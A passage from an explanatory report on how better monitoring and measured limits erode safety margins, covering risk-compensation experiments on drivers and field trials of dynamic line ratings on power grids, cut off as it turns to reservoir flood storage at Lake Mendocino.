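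Better monitoring can also expose faults. Bailey describes a large particle collider where nobody realised for the first five years that nearby electric trains were disturbing its measurements. Current from the railway was leaking through the machine's vacuum pipe, and physicists found it only after improved monitoring showed odd variations in the magnetic field. In the invented example, a shift of 200 amperes is two standard deviations of the old error but four of the new one, so it should be easier to spot. But the operator needs something independent to compare the readings with.

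Engineers can avoid assuming a bell curve by using the record of past errors. ACER's *Day-Ahead Capacity Calculation Methodology of the Core Capacity Calculation Region* (2026), a rule from the EU's energy regulators' agency, requires grid companies to set the margin at the 90th percentile of the past differences between expected and actual flows. They must make the first calculation by 30 September 2028. Until regulators approve the resulting proposal, the margin is 10% of a line's maximum flow. The percentile captures errors that were common during the year, but a fault that occurs 1% of the time hardly changes it. The rule covers capacity offered to the market a day ahead, so operators still have time to correct an expected overload, but Roald and Andersson warn that relying heavily on such corrections is risky because they may not be available.

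### More hours, more accidents

All these figures are per hour. Suppose the company chooses the break-even margin and the monitoring also lets it use the line for 20% more hours. At the unchanged risk of 0.292%, the expected number of overloads rises from 29 in 10,000 hours to 35 in 12,000 hours. If the same share of overloads turn into accidents, the company should expect 20% more accidents.

To keep the total at 29, the company would have to reduce the risk per hour by a sixth, which requires a margin of 235 amperes instead of 227. If it halves the margin and adds the extra hours, it should expect 117 overloads, four times as many as before. With the full margin of 300 amperes, it could run the line for almost 13 times as many hours before the total returned to 29.

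The share of overloads that cause accidents may not stay the same either. A limit on the chance of an overload does not limit its size, and operators can often tolerate a small, brief one. When a fault causes an overload in the example, the line exceeds its limit by an average of 19 amperes if the operator has kept the full margin and 64 amperes if she has halved it.

### When the fixed limit is the dangerous one

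A fixed limit can be too high in bad weather, as EPRI found on some real lines. Suppose the line's fixed limit is 900 amperes all year. On nine days out of ten the line can carry 1,200 amperes, but on the tenth, which is hot and still, it can carry only 850. An operator who always uses the full 900 amperes overloads the line one day in ten.

With a measured limit and a margin of 150 amperes, she sends 1,050 amperes on ordinary days and 700 on still days. Her average load rises from 900 to 1,015 amperes, and her average margin falls from 265 to 150. The chance of an overload still falls from 10% to 0.135%, or to 0.975% if the new sensor has the 1% fault, because the old margin was mostly there on days when she didn't need it.

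All of the safety gain comes from sending less on still days. If she raises the load on ordinary days but keeps sending 900 amperes on still ones, the risk stays above 10%. The measured limit, with its occasional fault, is riskier than the fixed one if the line's true capacity drops below 900 amperes on fewer than about 1 day in 100.

ACER wants grid companies to replace seasonal limits with limits that follow the weather wherever the benefits exceed the costs.

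### Why free information should help, and whom it helps

There is a general argument that the operator can't lose from better monitoring. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, its user can achieve any expected losses achievable with the other. He proved that this holds whenever adding random noise to the better source could reproduce the poorer one.

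The example meets this condition. If the operator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 87 amperes to each new reading, the result is as unreliable as the old readings (the square root of 50² + 87² is about 100). She could then do whatever she did before, and she would choose something else only if she expected it to be better. Free information therefore cannot make a single rational decision-maker worse off by her own goals.

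Her goals may include more than safety, so she can accept more risk in exchange for more power and still consider herself better off. The guarantee also applies only to the best use of the information. With the 4s fault, keeping the 3s margin slightly increased the risk, but a fixed margin isn't necessarily the best use of the new readings.

The benefit of better information also depends on the decision-maker's beliefs. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* states that better information leaves her expected loss no higher under her own "subjective prior", meaning the probabilities she assigned beforehand. If she wrongly believes that faults never happen, she will expect a risk of 0.135% after halving the margin, but the actual risk will be 0.975%.

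The margin that is best for the company can still leave its customers worse off. Suppose that sending the extra 150 amperes earns the company $1,000 an hour, and that each overload costs it $50,000 and costs its customers $500,000. If the company halves the margin, its own expected losses rise by $341 an hour compared with before the monitoring, so it gains $659 an hour. Keeping the full margin would gain it only $135 an hour. The company therefore halves the margin, and its customers' expected losses rise by $3,413 an hour. If it also had to pay for its customers' losses, halving the margin would cost it $2,755 an hour, while keeping the full margin would gain it $1,482 an hour.

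### When several people respond

Blackwell's argument also assumes that nothing else changes when the operator gets better information. That assumption fails if other people know she has it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. If they choose at the same time, they make equal profits. If one can see the other's output before choosing, the other produces more, knowing that its rival will see this and cut back. With a price of 12 minus total output and no costs, the better-informed firm's profit falls from 16 to 9. It would like to promise to ignore what it sees, but its rival wouldn't believe it. An operator could be in a similar position if a regulator or customer who knows about her new sensor insists that she use the capacity it reveals.

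Information can even hurt everybody. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) describes two groups of drivers with the same start and destination. Both know a direct road, and each also knows a different route through a halfway point. At first every trip takes 2.5 units of time. Then the larger group learns of the road that the smaller group takes to the halfway point. Many drivers in the larger group switch to that road, and the congestion pushes the smaller group onto the direct road, which most of the larger group had been using. Once all drivers have settled on their best routes, every trip takes 2.75 units, or 10% longer, even for the group that gained information.

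The paradox can't occur on certain simple networks, but Acemoglu and colleagues think few real road networks are that simple. Their proof shows that it can occur on all other networks for some combination of travel times, but not how often it does.

Their example is about delay, but a similar problem can arise with safety margins. Suppose two companies rely on the same backup line, and both see that it has 150 amperes to spare. Each increases the load on its own line by 150 amperes, expecting the backup to take the extra if that line fails. Each plan is safe on its own, but if a storm brings down both lines, the backup will be overloaded by 150 amperes, even though both companies read its limit correctly.

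## Experiments on drivers given better protection or better information

In the invented example, the operator could safely use about half of the margin that better monitoring seemed to release. Experiments can show whether people use more than is safe. Researchers have run many of these experiments on drivers, who can use up a safety gain simply by driving faster.

Some of these experiments gave drivers better protection, such as brakes or seat belts, and others gave them better information, such as a view through fog. A sensor on a power line is like the second kind because it gives the operator only information.

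### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They help most on slippery roads. Few cars had them in the early 1980s. Aschenbrenner and Biehl used them to test risk homeostasis theory, which predicts that better brakes will bring no lasting benefit. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

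Vrolix (2006) summarises the results in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the otherwise identical taxis without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers of the taxis with anti-lock brakes went faster, turned more sharply and kept less accurately to their lanes. They also braked very hard more often, and got into more situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl then analysed another year of accidents at the same company and again found no difference in their number or severity, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

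Random assignment means that bolder drivers could not have chosen the better brakes. But a trial like this needs many crashes to tell a full offset from a partial one. One forecast for Germany was that anti-lock brakes on every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%. A trial would need about 1,200 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction, and about 2,800 for a 10% reduction. Few taxi companies have that many, so the Munich result doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

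The drivers could also tell which brakes they had, because the pedal vibrates when the system is working. That is mostly an advantage for this question, since drivers can only respond to a safety gain they know about. It would be a bigger problem if the people who rated the driving knew which cars had the new brakes, because judgements of driving style are easy to bias.

Evans, who worked for General Motors, interprets the trial more favourably in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*. The crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they seemed to prevent, so Evans thinks the brakes reduced total harm. The extra year of data showed no difference in severity, so it doesn't support this.

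### Anti-lock brakes in crash records

Evans also compared crashes of seven General Motors models that had no anti-lock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. In Texas, 20.0% of the 1991 cars' crashes happened on wet roads, compared with 15.7% of the 1992 cars' crashes. Some of this difference also appeared in models whose brakes had not changed. After correcting for that, Evans estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced the risk of a crash on wet roads by 18% in Texas and by 10% in five states combined.

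This method assumes that the brakes make no difference on dry roads. If drivers with anti-lock brakes crash more often in the dry, the wet share of their crashes falls even if they are no safer in the wet. Vrolix reports some evidence of this from Evans and Gerrish (1996), which is in the fourth row of the table. The other rows come from Evans. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| Type of crash | Change in risk with anti-lock brakes |
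|---|---|
| Any crash on a wet road | −10% (±3) |
| Running into the car ahead, wet road | −32% (±8) |
| Being hit from behind, wet road | +30% (±14) |
| Running into a moving car ahead, dry road | +23% (±15) |
| Hitting a pedestrian | −22% (±11) |
| Rolling over | +39% (±16) |

Some of the increases have causes other than risk compensation. Even a careful driver whose car stops in a shorter distance is more likely to be hit from behind by a car with ordinary brakes. Cars may roll over more often because people drive them faster, but also because a driver who can still steer while braking may steer off the road.

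The pattern of deaths is also the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Vrolix cites Farmer and colleagues (1997), who found that cars with anti-lock brakes were in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but had a 24% higher risk of a crash that killed one of their own occupants. In Australia, Delaney and Newstead (2004) found that the brakes reduced several kinds of collision between vehicles but increased the risk of running off the road by 36%, with no net change in risk.

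Another possible explanation is that people didn't know how to use the brakes. TRL, a British transport research organisation, surveyed drivers and found that women with anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women without them. Drivers who knew more about the brakes reported fewer accidents, but even the best-informed did only about as well as drivers with ordinary brakes, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

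Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, seems to have done better. Early estimates of the reduction in crashes were as high as 35%. de Winter and Kovácsová (2016), in *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement*, cite it as a technology that improves road safety, though they worry that letting learners practise emergencies with it could make them overconfident. Drivers rarely notice it working on ordinary trips, so it gives them little reason to drive faster. *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems* (2013) concludes from German accident data that stability control and anti-lock brakes both reduce the damage in accidents that other drivers cause. This finding concerns damage once an accident happens, so it does not show whether people with the equipment have more accidents.

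### Seat belts and the dispute over Peltzman's estimates

Peltzman's finding that the US safety rules had saved no lives depended on a forecast of deaths without them. He used data from 1947 to 1972 and a model of how factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers affected road deaths. A forecast that was 10% too low would have hidden a real benefit of about 10%. The 1977 critique found many errors in the data, and the model could not even predict death rates in years before the rules.

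Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added factors Peltzman had left out, including the weight of cars, trucks' share of traffic, and how much people drove on rural roads and motorways. Vrolix reports that they found some increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but much too small to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

Seat-belt laws provide a narrower test. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin (1986) found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were cautious about blaming the belts. In the United States, Evans and Graham (1991) estimated that belt laws reduced deaths in cars by about 8%. Because this was in line with engineers' predictions, Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis. They also found 8.7% more pedestrian deaths and 14.3% more cyclist deaths in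 states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else. Weaker enforcement should produce a smaller side effect, so belts probably did not cause all of this increase.

Observations of Canadian drivers give even less support to a large offset. When Newfoundland introduced a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, but it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Observers in both provinces recorded speeds, following distances and behaviour at junctions. Driving changed similarly in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways.

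People do seem to respond to protection when they can feel the contrast with going without it. Vrolix describes a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller (1988) in which people who first drove without a belt sped up after putting one on. In Janssen's (1994) test on 105 km of Dutch motorway, drivers who normally went without a belt drove faster when they had to wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers also tended to follow other cars more closely.

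### A helmet that protected nobody

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether safety equipment can make people bolder even when it has nothing to do with the risk they are taking. According to the University of Bath's *Helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking*, they gave 40 people a bicycle helmet and 40 a baseball cap, and told them it was only there to hold an eye tracker. The participants then inflated an animated balloon on a screen, a standard test in which players win more with each pump but lose their winnings if the balloon bursts. People in helmets took more risks and scored higher on a measure of sensation-seeking.

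Peltzman's model can't explain this result because a helmet doesn't protect anyone from losing at a computer game. If the effect is real, feeling safe in one way makes people less careful in others. But 80 people is a small sample for comparing two groups, and other psychologists have challenged the conclusion.

The experiment also didn't involve any cycling. In a separate study of cyclists, people who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while people who didn't usually wear one rode at the same speed either way. Compensation may take more than a single session to develop, or regular wearers may feel uneasy without their helmets. Studies of whether skiers who wear helmets go faster have had conflicting results.

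### Helping drivers to see

Some cars have an infrared camera that shows the driver the road through fog or darkness. Stanton and Pinto (2000), in *Behavioural Compensation by Drivers of a Simulator when using a Vision Enhancement*, tested a simulated version on 11 students, with the infrared picture projected over the view ahead. Each student drove six ten-minute runs: by day, at night, at night with the display, in fog, in fog with the display, and in fog when the display failed. Visibility in the fog was 50 metres without the display.

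The students drove faster with the display than without it, both at night and in fog. In fog they also overtook more. In the last run the screen went white, and they had to turn the system off and on again. The system worked as before afterwards, but they drove at about the speed they had chosen in fog without it.

All the drivers did the runs in the same order, so practice may have made the later ones faster. But practice does not explain why the drivers slowed down after the failure. More seriously, Stanton and Pinto concluded that the extra speed had restored the original level of risk, although they measured only speed and overtaking.

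Driving faster may not add risk if the driver can also see further. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. If she can see 50 metres, she can drive at 40 mph and still stop within that distance. If the display lets her see 100 metres, she can stop within that distance from 63 mph. But if the display goes blank at 63 mph with a stationary car 50 metres ahead, she will hit it at 59 mph.

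A white screen is also an unusually obvious failure. The students slowed down because they had seen the system break, and they would have had no reason to slow down if the display had looked normal but left out the stationary car.

Kovordányi, Alm and Ohlsson tried to keep the benefit of night vision without encouraging people to speed. Their display stayed dark until the system detected a pedestrian or an animal, so it also worked as a collision warning. In a simulator, 23 students each drove for 30 minutes with this version and 30 minutes with a display that was always on, with about half starting on each. They drove about 5 km/h slower with the warning version, but the difference was not significant. Six said they had chosen their speed by feel instead of looking at the speedometer, and for these six the difference was 12 km/h.

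The students reacted to hazards at about the same average distance with both displays, but much more consistently with the warning version. Eye-tracking worked for only three students, who spent between 38% and 75% of the time looking at the display that was always on. All 23 students preferred the warning version. Kovordányi and colleagues did not test the students without any display, so the experiment can't show how much of the safety gain from night vision they lost by changing how they drove. It does suggest that designers can reduce this loss by showing people less of the information they could use to go faster.

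Road lighting is a much larger test of better visibility. Vrolix describes a Norwegian study in which Assum and colleagues (1999) recorded the speeds of more than 270,000 vehicles before and after lights were installed, and compared them with speeds on an unlit section of the same road. Drivers went faster on the lit road and reported being somewhat less alert. But in a review of many lighting projects, Elvik (2004) found that new lights reduced fatal accidents in the dark by an average of 64%, and injury accidents by 28%. Because these figures are based on accident counts, they already include the effects of any extra speed. They may overstate the benefit, since authorities tend to install lights where there have been many accidents, and some of those roads would have improved anyway. About a fifth of the estimates in the review showed an increase in accidents.

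Ward and Wilde (1996) observed drivers at an unguarded railway crossing before and after the view along the track was improved. Drivers approached faster afterwards, and Ward and Wilde found no net safety benefit, so the change in behaviour seems to have cancelled out the whole gain. Drivers at a similar crossing where the view stayed the same did not change their behaviour. However, the study covers only one improved crossing, and its conclusion is based on how drivers approached because collisions with trains are much too rare to count at a single site.

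Extra information can also increase accidents. Some traffic lights in Israel had a flashing green phase to warn drivers that amber was coming. Vrolix reports that Hakkert and Mahalel (1978) found that crashes increased, apparently because some drivers sped up to get through. Klein and colleagues (1983) filmed junctions and found that the flashing also made drivers decide early to go. Some then changed their minds and braked, which led to more rear-end crashes.

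Painted pedestrian crossings can have a similar effect when they make a road look safer than it is. Zegeer and colleagues (2002) compared 1,000 marked crossings with 1,000 similar unmarked ones in 30 US cities, all without traffic lights or stop signs. On two-lane roads the markings made no significant difference. On busy roads with more lanes, pedestrians were more likely to be hit at marked crossings, and the gap grew with traffic. One possible reason is that people at a marked crossing do not check for another car in the next lane once one car has stopped for them.

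### Drivers who pay less attention

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and does part of the driver's job by keeping a set time gap. In a simulator study that Vrolix describes, Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998) found that people using it drove faster, got closer to other cars and braked harder. Ward and colleagues (1995) got similar results for speed and distance on a real highway, where drivers using it also failed to give way more often.

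Studies that measure only speed and distance can miss part of the offset. Stanton and colleagues (1997) found that adaptive cruise control changed neither, but when the system failed, 4 of their 12 drivers hit the car in front. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) asked 18 drivers on a test track to press the brake when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. The drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often when using adaptive cruise control. In another simulator study, Nilsson (1995) told drivers about the system's limits, but those using it still hit a line of stopped cars more often than those without it.

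These were early systems, and the drivers had little time to get used to them. More experience might teach drivers when to take over, but it might also make them trust the system more if failures are rare.

### Safer drivers, more driving

In most of these experiments, all the participants drove, and researchers measured how they drove. A trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, also showed that a safety measure can change how many people drive. De Winter and Kovácsová describe how researchers randomly assigned more than 16,000 secondary-school students between 1977 and 1981 to about 70 hours of driver education, a 20-hour course, or no course.

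Students who finished the long course and got a licence had 0.102 crashes per driver in the first six months, 16% fewer than the 0.122 among licensed drivers in the control group. Part of this difference may be due to weaker students dropping out. But the long-course group also got their licences sooner. After six months, 71% had one, compared with 59% of the control group.

Lund and colleagues (1986) re-analysed the data for everyone assigned to each group and found that students in the long-course group were 16% more likely to have a licence and 11% more likely to have crashed. The original analysis found no significant difference in crashes per assigned student. In both analyses, the course did not reduce the total number of crashes, though its graduates may have been slightly safer drivers.

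### How large the offset is, and what carries over to organisations

Drivers usually offset only part of a safety gain. For protection that they rarely notice, such as seat belts, the offset is probably well under half. For anti-lock brakes, the offset in the number of crashes may have been nearly complete, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to bolder driving. The offset varies more for information, from a small part of the gain with road lighting to all of it at the railway crossing.

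Vrolix lists conditions that Elvik expects to make the offset larger. Among other things, drivers should respond more if they can easily notice the measure, if it prevents accidents instead of making them less severe, if they gain something by changing their behaviour, and if they were already being careful because of the danger it removes. The last condition probably explains why information can produce such a large offset. People slow down in fog because they can't see, so they speed up when they can. Similarly, an operator who keeps a safety margin because she doesn't know the limit loses her reason for it when a sensor shows her the limit.

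People also need enough freedom to change what they do. *Risk homeostasis theory* (Hoyes) describes a simulation in which drivers could fully cancel a change in risk by adjusting how they drove, and on some measures they more than cancelled it. Hedlund (2000), whom Vrolix also cites, argues that people will not compensate if somebody tightly controls their behaviour. A control-room operator who must stay below a rating is controlled in this way, but the company that sets the rating is not, so the company's response matters most.

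The Munich taxi drivers are the closest of these groups to professional operators, since they drove for a living, but they chose their own speed from moment to moment. A company usually needs an engineering study, and sometimes a regulator's approval, before it can raise a limit, which gives people time to find a faulty sensor. But once it does, every operator on every shift can use the extra capacity, including those who would have been cautious if left to themselves.

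Companies can also increase their exposure much more than drivers can. A grid company with a higher limit can sell the extra capacity whenever there is demand for it, while a commuter with better brakes still has the same journeys to make.

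## Field trials of measured limits on power lines, reservoirs and ships

Grid companies, dam managers and ports have tried replacing fixed limits with measured ones. Their trials show how much capacity the fixed limits left unused and how often those limits were too high, but they provide much less information about accidents.

### What sets a power line's rating

Current and sunshine heat a wire, while moving air and radiation cool it. The temperature settles where heating and cooling are equal:

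I²R + sun = air cooling + radiation

Here I is the current and R is the wire's resistance. To rate a line, engineers set the wire at its highest permitted temperature and solve for the current:

I = √((air cooling + radiation − sun) / R)

A line's rating rises only with the square root of its net cooling. In CIGRE's example, a stronger breeze raised the rating from 750 to 1,200 amperes, a 1.6-fold increase that takes 2.56 times as much net cooling. Heat in the wire rises with the square of the current, so an operator who sends 10% too much current produces 21% more heat.

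According to *Leveraging the Existing German Transmission Grid with Dynamic Line Rating* (2023), a power line has four to five times as much capacity in cold air with a strong crosswind as it does at 40°C with little wind. The paper's model rates each line by the stretch with the worst weather.

Besides fixed ratings, companies use temperature-adjusted ratings, which follow the air temperature but assume a fixed wind speed, and dynamic ratings, which also follow the wind. Tsuchida (2026), in *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings*, cites an analysis by NREL, a US government laboratory that has calculated hourly ratings for about 52,000 American lines over seven years of weather. In that analysis, air temperature and wind speed had the largest effects on capacity, so a temperature-adjusted rating accounts for only one of the two most important factors.

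Some dynamic line-rating systems infer the wind from the temperature of the wire. Sensors on a pylon measure how far the wire sags, which indicates its temperature. Software then calculates how much wind would explain that temperature, and from this the largest safe current. The method is least accurate on a lightly loaded line, where the wire is barely warmer than the air and a small temperature error becomes a large wind error.

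### How often the fixed rating was too high

Engel, Marmillo and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Operational Efficiencies and Risks*, compared all three ratings on one line in Massachusetts for a year. National Grid, which owns the line, did the study with LineVision, which makes the sensors. On average, the dynamic rating was 34% above the fixed one in summer and 19% above in winter. But it was below the fixed rating 7% of the time in summer and 23% in winter.

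The temperature-adjusted rating did worse than the fixed one. It exceeded the dynamic rating 22% of the time in summer and 27% in winter, mostly at night, when the air cools and the wind drops. When the seasons are weighted by length, the fixed rating was too high for about 14% of the year and the temperature-adjusted rating for about 24%. On this line, partial information would have given operators too high a limit more often.

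Results from other trials differ widely. Great River Energy, a power cooperative in Minnesota, put sensors on ten lines, and Tsuchida gives results for one of them from July 2024 to July 2025. In summer the dynamic rating averaged 50.5% above the old seasonal rating, though it was lower 2% to 3% of the time. The winter was warmer than the seasonal rating assumed, so the temperature-adjusted rating averaged 8.8% below it. The seasonal rating had therefore depended on cooling from wind that nobody was measuring. With wind included, the dynamic rating averaged 22.5% above the seasonal one that winter.

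T&D World's *Oncor Portends a Dynamic Future* reports that dynamic capacity at the Texas company Oncor was above the fixed rating more than 98% of the time. AES's *Lessons from first deployment of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024) gives LineVision's estimates for five lines in Indiana and Ohio, calculated from past weather before anyone installed a sensor.

| Lines | Average gain over fixed rating | Time fixed rating was too high |
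|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues, summer | 34% | 7% |
| Engel and colleagues, winter | 19% | 23% |
| Great River Energy, summer | 51% | 2–3% |
| Oncor | Not given | Under 2% |
| AES, five lines, summer (estimate) | 9–27% | 6–24% |
| AES, five lines, winter (estimate) | 7–81% | 0–30% |

Some of this spread comes from differences in the fixed ratings. National Grid assumed a wind speed of 0.91 metres per second, about 50% higher than the 0.61 in CIGRE's example. When engineers assume a higher wind speed, they gain less by measuring the wind, and the actual wind falls below the assumed speed more often.

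In every row, the dynamic rating serves as the true limit. But Latitude Media's *Behind the scenes of the country's largest dynamic line rating deployment* says each vendor has a different system and there is no standard way to measure accuracy. If a system reads too high, the fixed rating will look more cautious than it is. Great River Energy checked its sensors' measurements against its own engineering model, and the two agreed closely.

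A rating that is too high does harm only if the line carries that much current. Engel and colleagues therefore see the danger as arising after a neighbouring line fails, when the line might have to carry its full rating.

### What operators did with the extra capacity

An average gain in capacity doesn't measure how much more power flowed, because other equipment is often the next limit. On one rural line that AES considered, that equipment would have allowed only about 2 megavolt-amperes more, compared with 100 on one of the city lines. T&D World's *One Year Later* reports that Great River Energy had up to 63% more capacity on hot summer evenings, when demand is highest, but constraints elsewhere in the system kept the company from using all of it.

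The clearest evidence that a company used the margin is financial. When a line reaches its limit, the grid operator has to turn down cheap power stations on one side and turn up expensive ones on the other. The Pennsylvania company PPL put dynamic ratings on a line between Juniata and Cumberland, and according to Tsuchida this cut these congestion costs by nearly $60 million. The equipment cost less than $1 million. These savings are only possible if the line carried more power than the old limit allowed.

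AES says the lower readings are equally valuable because they show when to send less power. Latitude Media's *Can AES rally utility support for dynamic line rating* reports that the measured limit on the first of AES's five lines averaged 61% above the fixed rating and 32% above the temperature-adjusted one. A company would have to publish its hourly current and measured limits from before and after the switch to measured limits to show that it had carried more power with fewer hours over the true limit. The published results only compare ratings with each other, so they show how much margin existed but not how much of it remained.

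### Forecasting the limit

Grid operators schedule power stations hours or days ahead, so they need to know what the limit will be. Interpolating between the two figures from CIGRE suggests that a line's capacity rises with about the 0.3 power of wind speed, which gives a rough idea of how much an error in the wind forecast matters.

| Forecast wind | Actual wind | Planned current | True limit | Excess |
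|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 1,200 A | 1,065 A | 13% |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 1,000 A | 750 A | 33% |

The forecast is wrong by 1 metre per second in both rows, but the error matters far more in light wind. A forecaster with a low average error could therefore still be dangerously wrong on evenings with light wind.

One remedy is to estimate the uncertainty of each forecast and subtract a margin for it. Rashkovska, Jančič and colleagues built such a system for ELES, which runs Slovenia's transmission grid, and described it in *Uncertainty Assessment of Dynamic Thermal Line Rating for Operational Use* (2022). The system repeats the heat calculation many times with randomly varied weather (a Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a range of possible limits. The operator can then choose a value near the bottom of that range.

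Errors on different lines can also occur together. *Robust Corrective Control Measures in Power Systems with Dynamic Line Rating* (2014) models the ratings of all the lines with a joint probability distribution, which can include these correlations. If the forecasts for two neighbouring lines are each too high in 5% of hours, and the errors are independent, both are too high in 0.25% of hours. That rises to 5%, twenty times as often, if the same lull in the wind causes both errors. Simultaneous errors matter because each line may be the other's backup.

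Machine learning can improve these forecasts by using past readings to learn how the wind at a pylon differs from a coarse weather forecast. A model can also learn to predict a cautious value directly, such as a limit that the true capacity will fall below only 1% of the time. That 1% is hard to check because the data contain very few examples of the weather in which accuracy matters most. A year of hourly data contains about 88 hours in the lowest 1%, and because calm weather lasts for hours at a time, these may come from only a couple of dozen separate nights.

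Grid companies have been slow to rely on AI for immediate decisions. *Mevcut elektrik şebekelerinde dijitalleşmeyle 330 GW'lık kapasite açılabilir* (Topbaş, 2026) reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) survey of 25 operators, in which 70% used AI widely for maintenance but only 23% did so for real-time operations, partly because its output is hard to explain and audit.

Vendors can also build caution into a forecast. Over six months at a site in the northern United States, the real-time dynamic rating was more than double the fixed rating a quarter of the time. The hour-ahead forecast was lower than the real-time rating because the vendor, Ampacimon, deliberately makes its forecasts conservative.

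### American rules

Order 881 requires companies to adjust line ratings hourly for air temperature and to leave the sun's heat out of the calculation at night. They must also forecast ratings ten days ahead, according to EPRI's *Dynamic Line Ratings*. The order exempts lines limited by something other than heat, such as voltage.

Companies are still putting the order into practice five years after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued it. According to Tsuchida, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, announced in March 2026 that it was the first regional operator to have the new ratings working. New England and California planned to follow in late 2026, and New York and the central states by 2028.

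The order doesn't require anyone to measure wind, so it makes universal the kind of rating that was too high for about a quarter of the year in Massachusetts. That result comes from only one line, and a company can protect itself by assuming less wind. But the night-time rule raises ratings at the time of day when Engel and colleagues found that the wind assumption failed most often.

FERC has been considering a rule on dynamic ratings since February 2022. It published an early proposal in June 2024 but had made no final decision by July 2026. A company that uses a suitable dynamic rating already satisfies Order 881. Order 1920, on long-term planning, requires companies to consider dynamic ratings when they decide what to build.

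In June 2026 FERC went further for large new customers such as data centres, ordering regional operators to evaluate dynamic ratings and similar technologies when they work out which grid upgrades a new customer needs. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose solutions if the operators did not find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). A month later FERC's chairman said the agency was considering financial incentives for these technologies (Howland, 2026, *FERC eyes ‘grid-enhancing technology’ incentives*).

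### Connecting customers to capacity that depends on the wind

Governments and companies mostly plan to use the gain to connect more customers and power stations. IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) says more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in queues for a grid connection. It estimates existing grids could take 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of the projects at the most advanced stage. Contracts that let the grid operator limit a customer's supply or output at certain times would make room for 750 to 900 gigawatts of this. The other 450 to 700 gigawatts would come from technology, including dynamic ratings, new wires and higher voltages.

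A second IEA report, from September 2026, gives a smaller figure for monitoring and control alone. According to the summary in *Smarter controls could make room for 330 GW on existing power grids* (Nordqvist, 2026), they could make room for up to 330 gigawatts on existing grids, which would cost about $100 billion to connect by expanding the grid instead. Nordqvist points out that this capacity is potential and not yet connected, and that adding up the gains from several tools can count the same spare capacity twice.

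American companies are making similar offers. In August 2026 the software company OATI asked for federal money to spread dynamic-rating software and AI-assisted dispatch. The "software-based initiative could unlock up to 20% more bulk capacity", according to the headline of Martucci (2026). The Energy Department has put $1.9 billion into advanced transmission projects, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission*.

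The IEA estimates that dynamic ratings add 20% to 30% to a line's capacity, but puts them in its lowest class for firm capacity, which is capacity available in all conditions. This matters because a new connection is hard to undo. Suppose a line has room for a new data centre only when the dynamic rating is above a certain level, which is 90% of the time. In the other 876 hours of the year, somebody has to cut the data centre's supply or reroute the power. An operator who uses spare capacity for an afternoon can stop when the wind drops, but once a customer depends on that capacity, the operator will be under pressure to believe a favourable reading.

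Wind farms fit this capacity better than data centres do because they produce most when the wind is also cooling the line, whereas data centres need power on still nights too. Contracts that let operators cut power to data centres could solve the problem, but only if operators make the cuts.

### Whether anyone keeps part of the gain

Oncor caps how far it will load a power line above its fixed rating, however high the measured limit. An Oncor study that Tsuchida cites estimated that 5% more capacity would relieve up to 60% of congestion, and that 10% would relieve most of it. If that holds elsewhere, a company whose dynamic rating averages 30% above the fixed one could leave most of the extra capacity unused and still get most of the savings from reduced congestion.

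A cap also limits the damage from an unmodelled error. With a cap of 10%, a sensor that reads far too high can raise the permitted load to at most 10% above the fixed rating. But the cap gives no protection in the hours when the fixed rating is itself too high. In those hours the company has to lower the permitted load to the measured limit.

Companies measure the benefits much more carefully than the failures. Engel and colleagues report capacity, and Tsuchida reports capacity, costs and savings. Neither reports how often lines overheated, sagged too low or tripped before and after the change. Tsuchida argues that if a sensor breaks, the operator at worst has to go back to the old rating. This holds only if the operator can tell that the sensor is broken, the load can return to its old level, and the old rating was safe that day. Whether loading many lines more heavily makes blackouts larger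 is a separate question that requires simulating the whole grid.

### Storing water in Lake Mendocino's flood space

Lake Mendocino in northern California supplies water in the dry summer and protects towns along the Russian River from winter floods. These purposes conflict because water stored for summer takes up space needed to catch floodwater. In 1959, the US Army Corps of Engineers set a fixed limit for each season, allowing managers to store 111,000 acre-feet in summer but only 68,400 in winter (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). Managers kept the other 42,600 acre-feet empty in winter, and if a storm filled any of it, they had to release the water.

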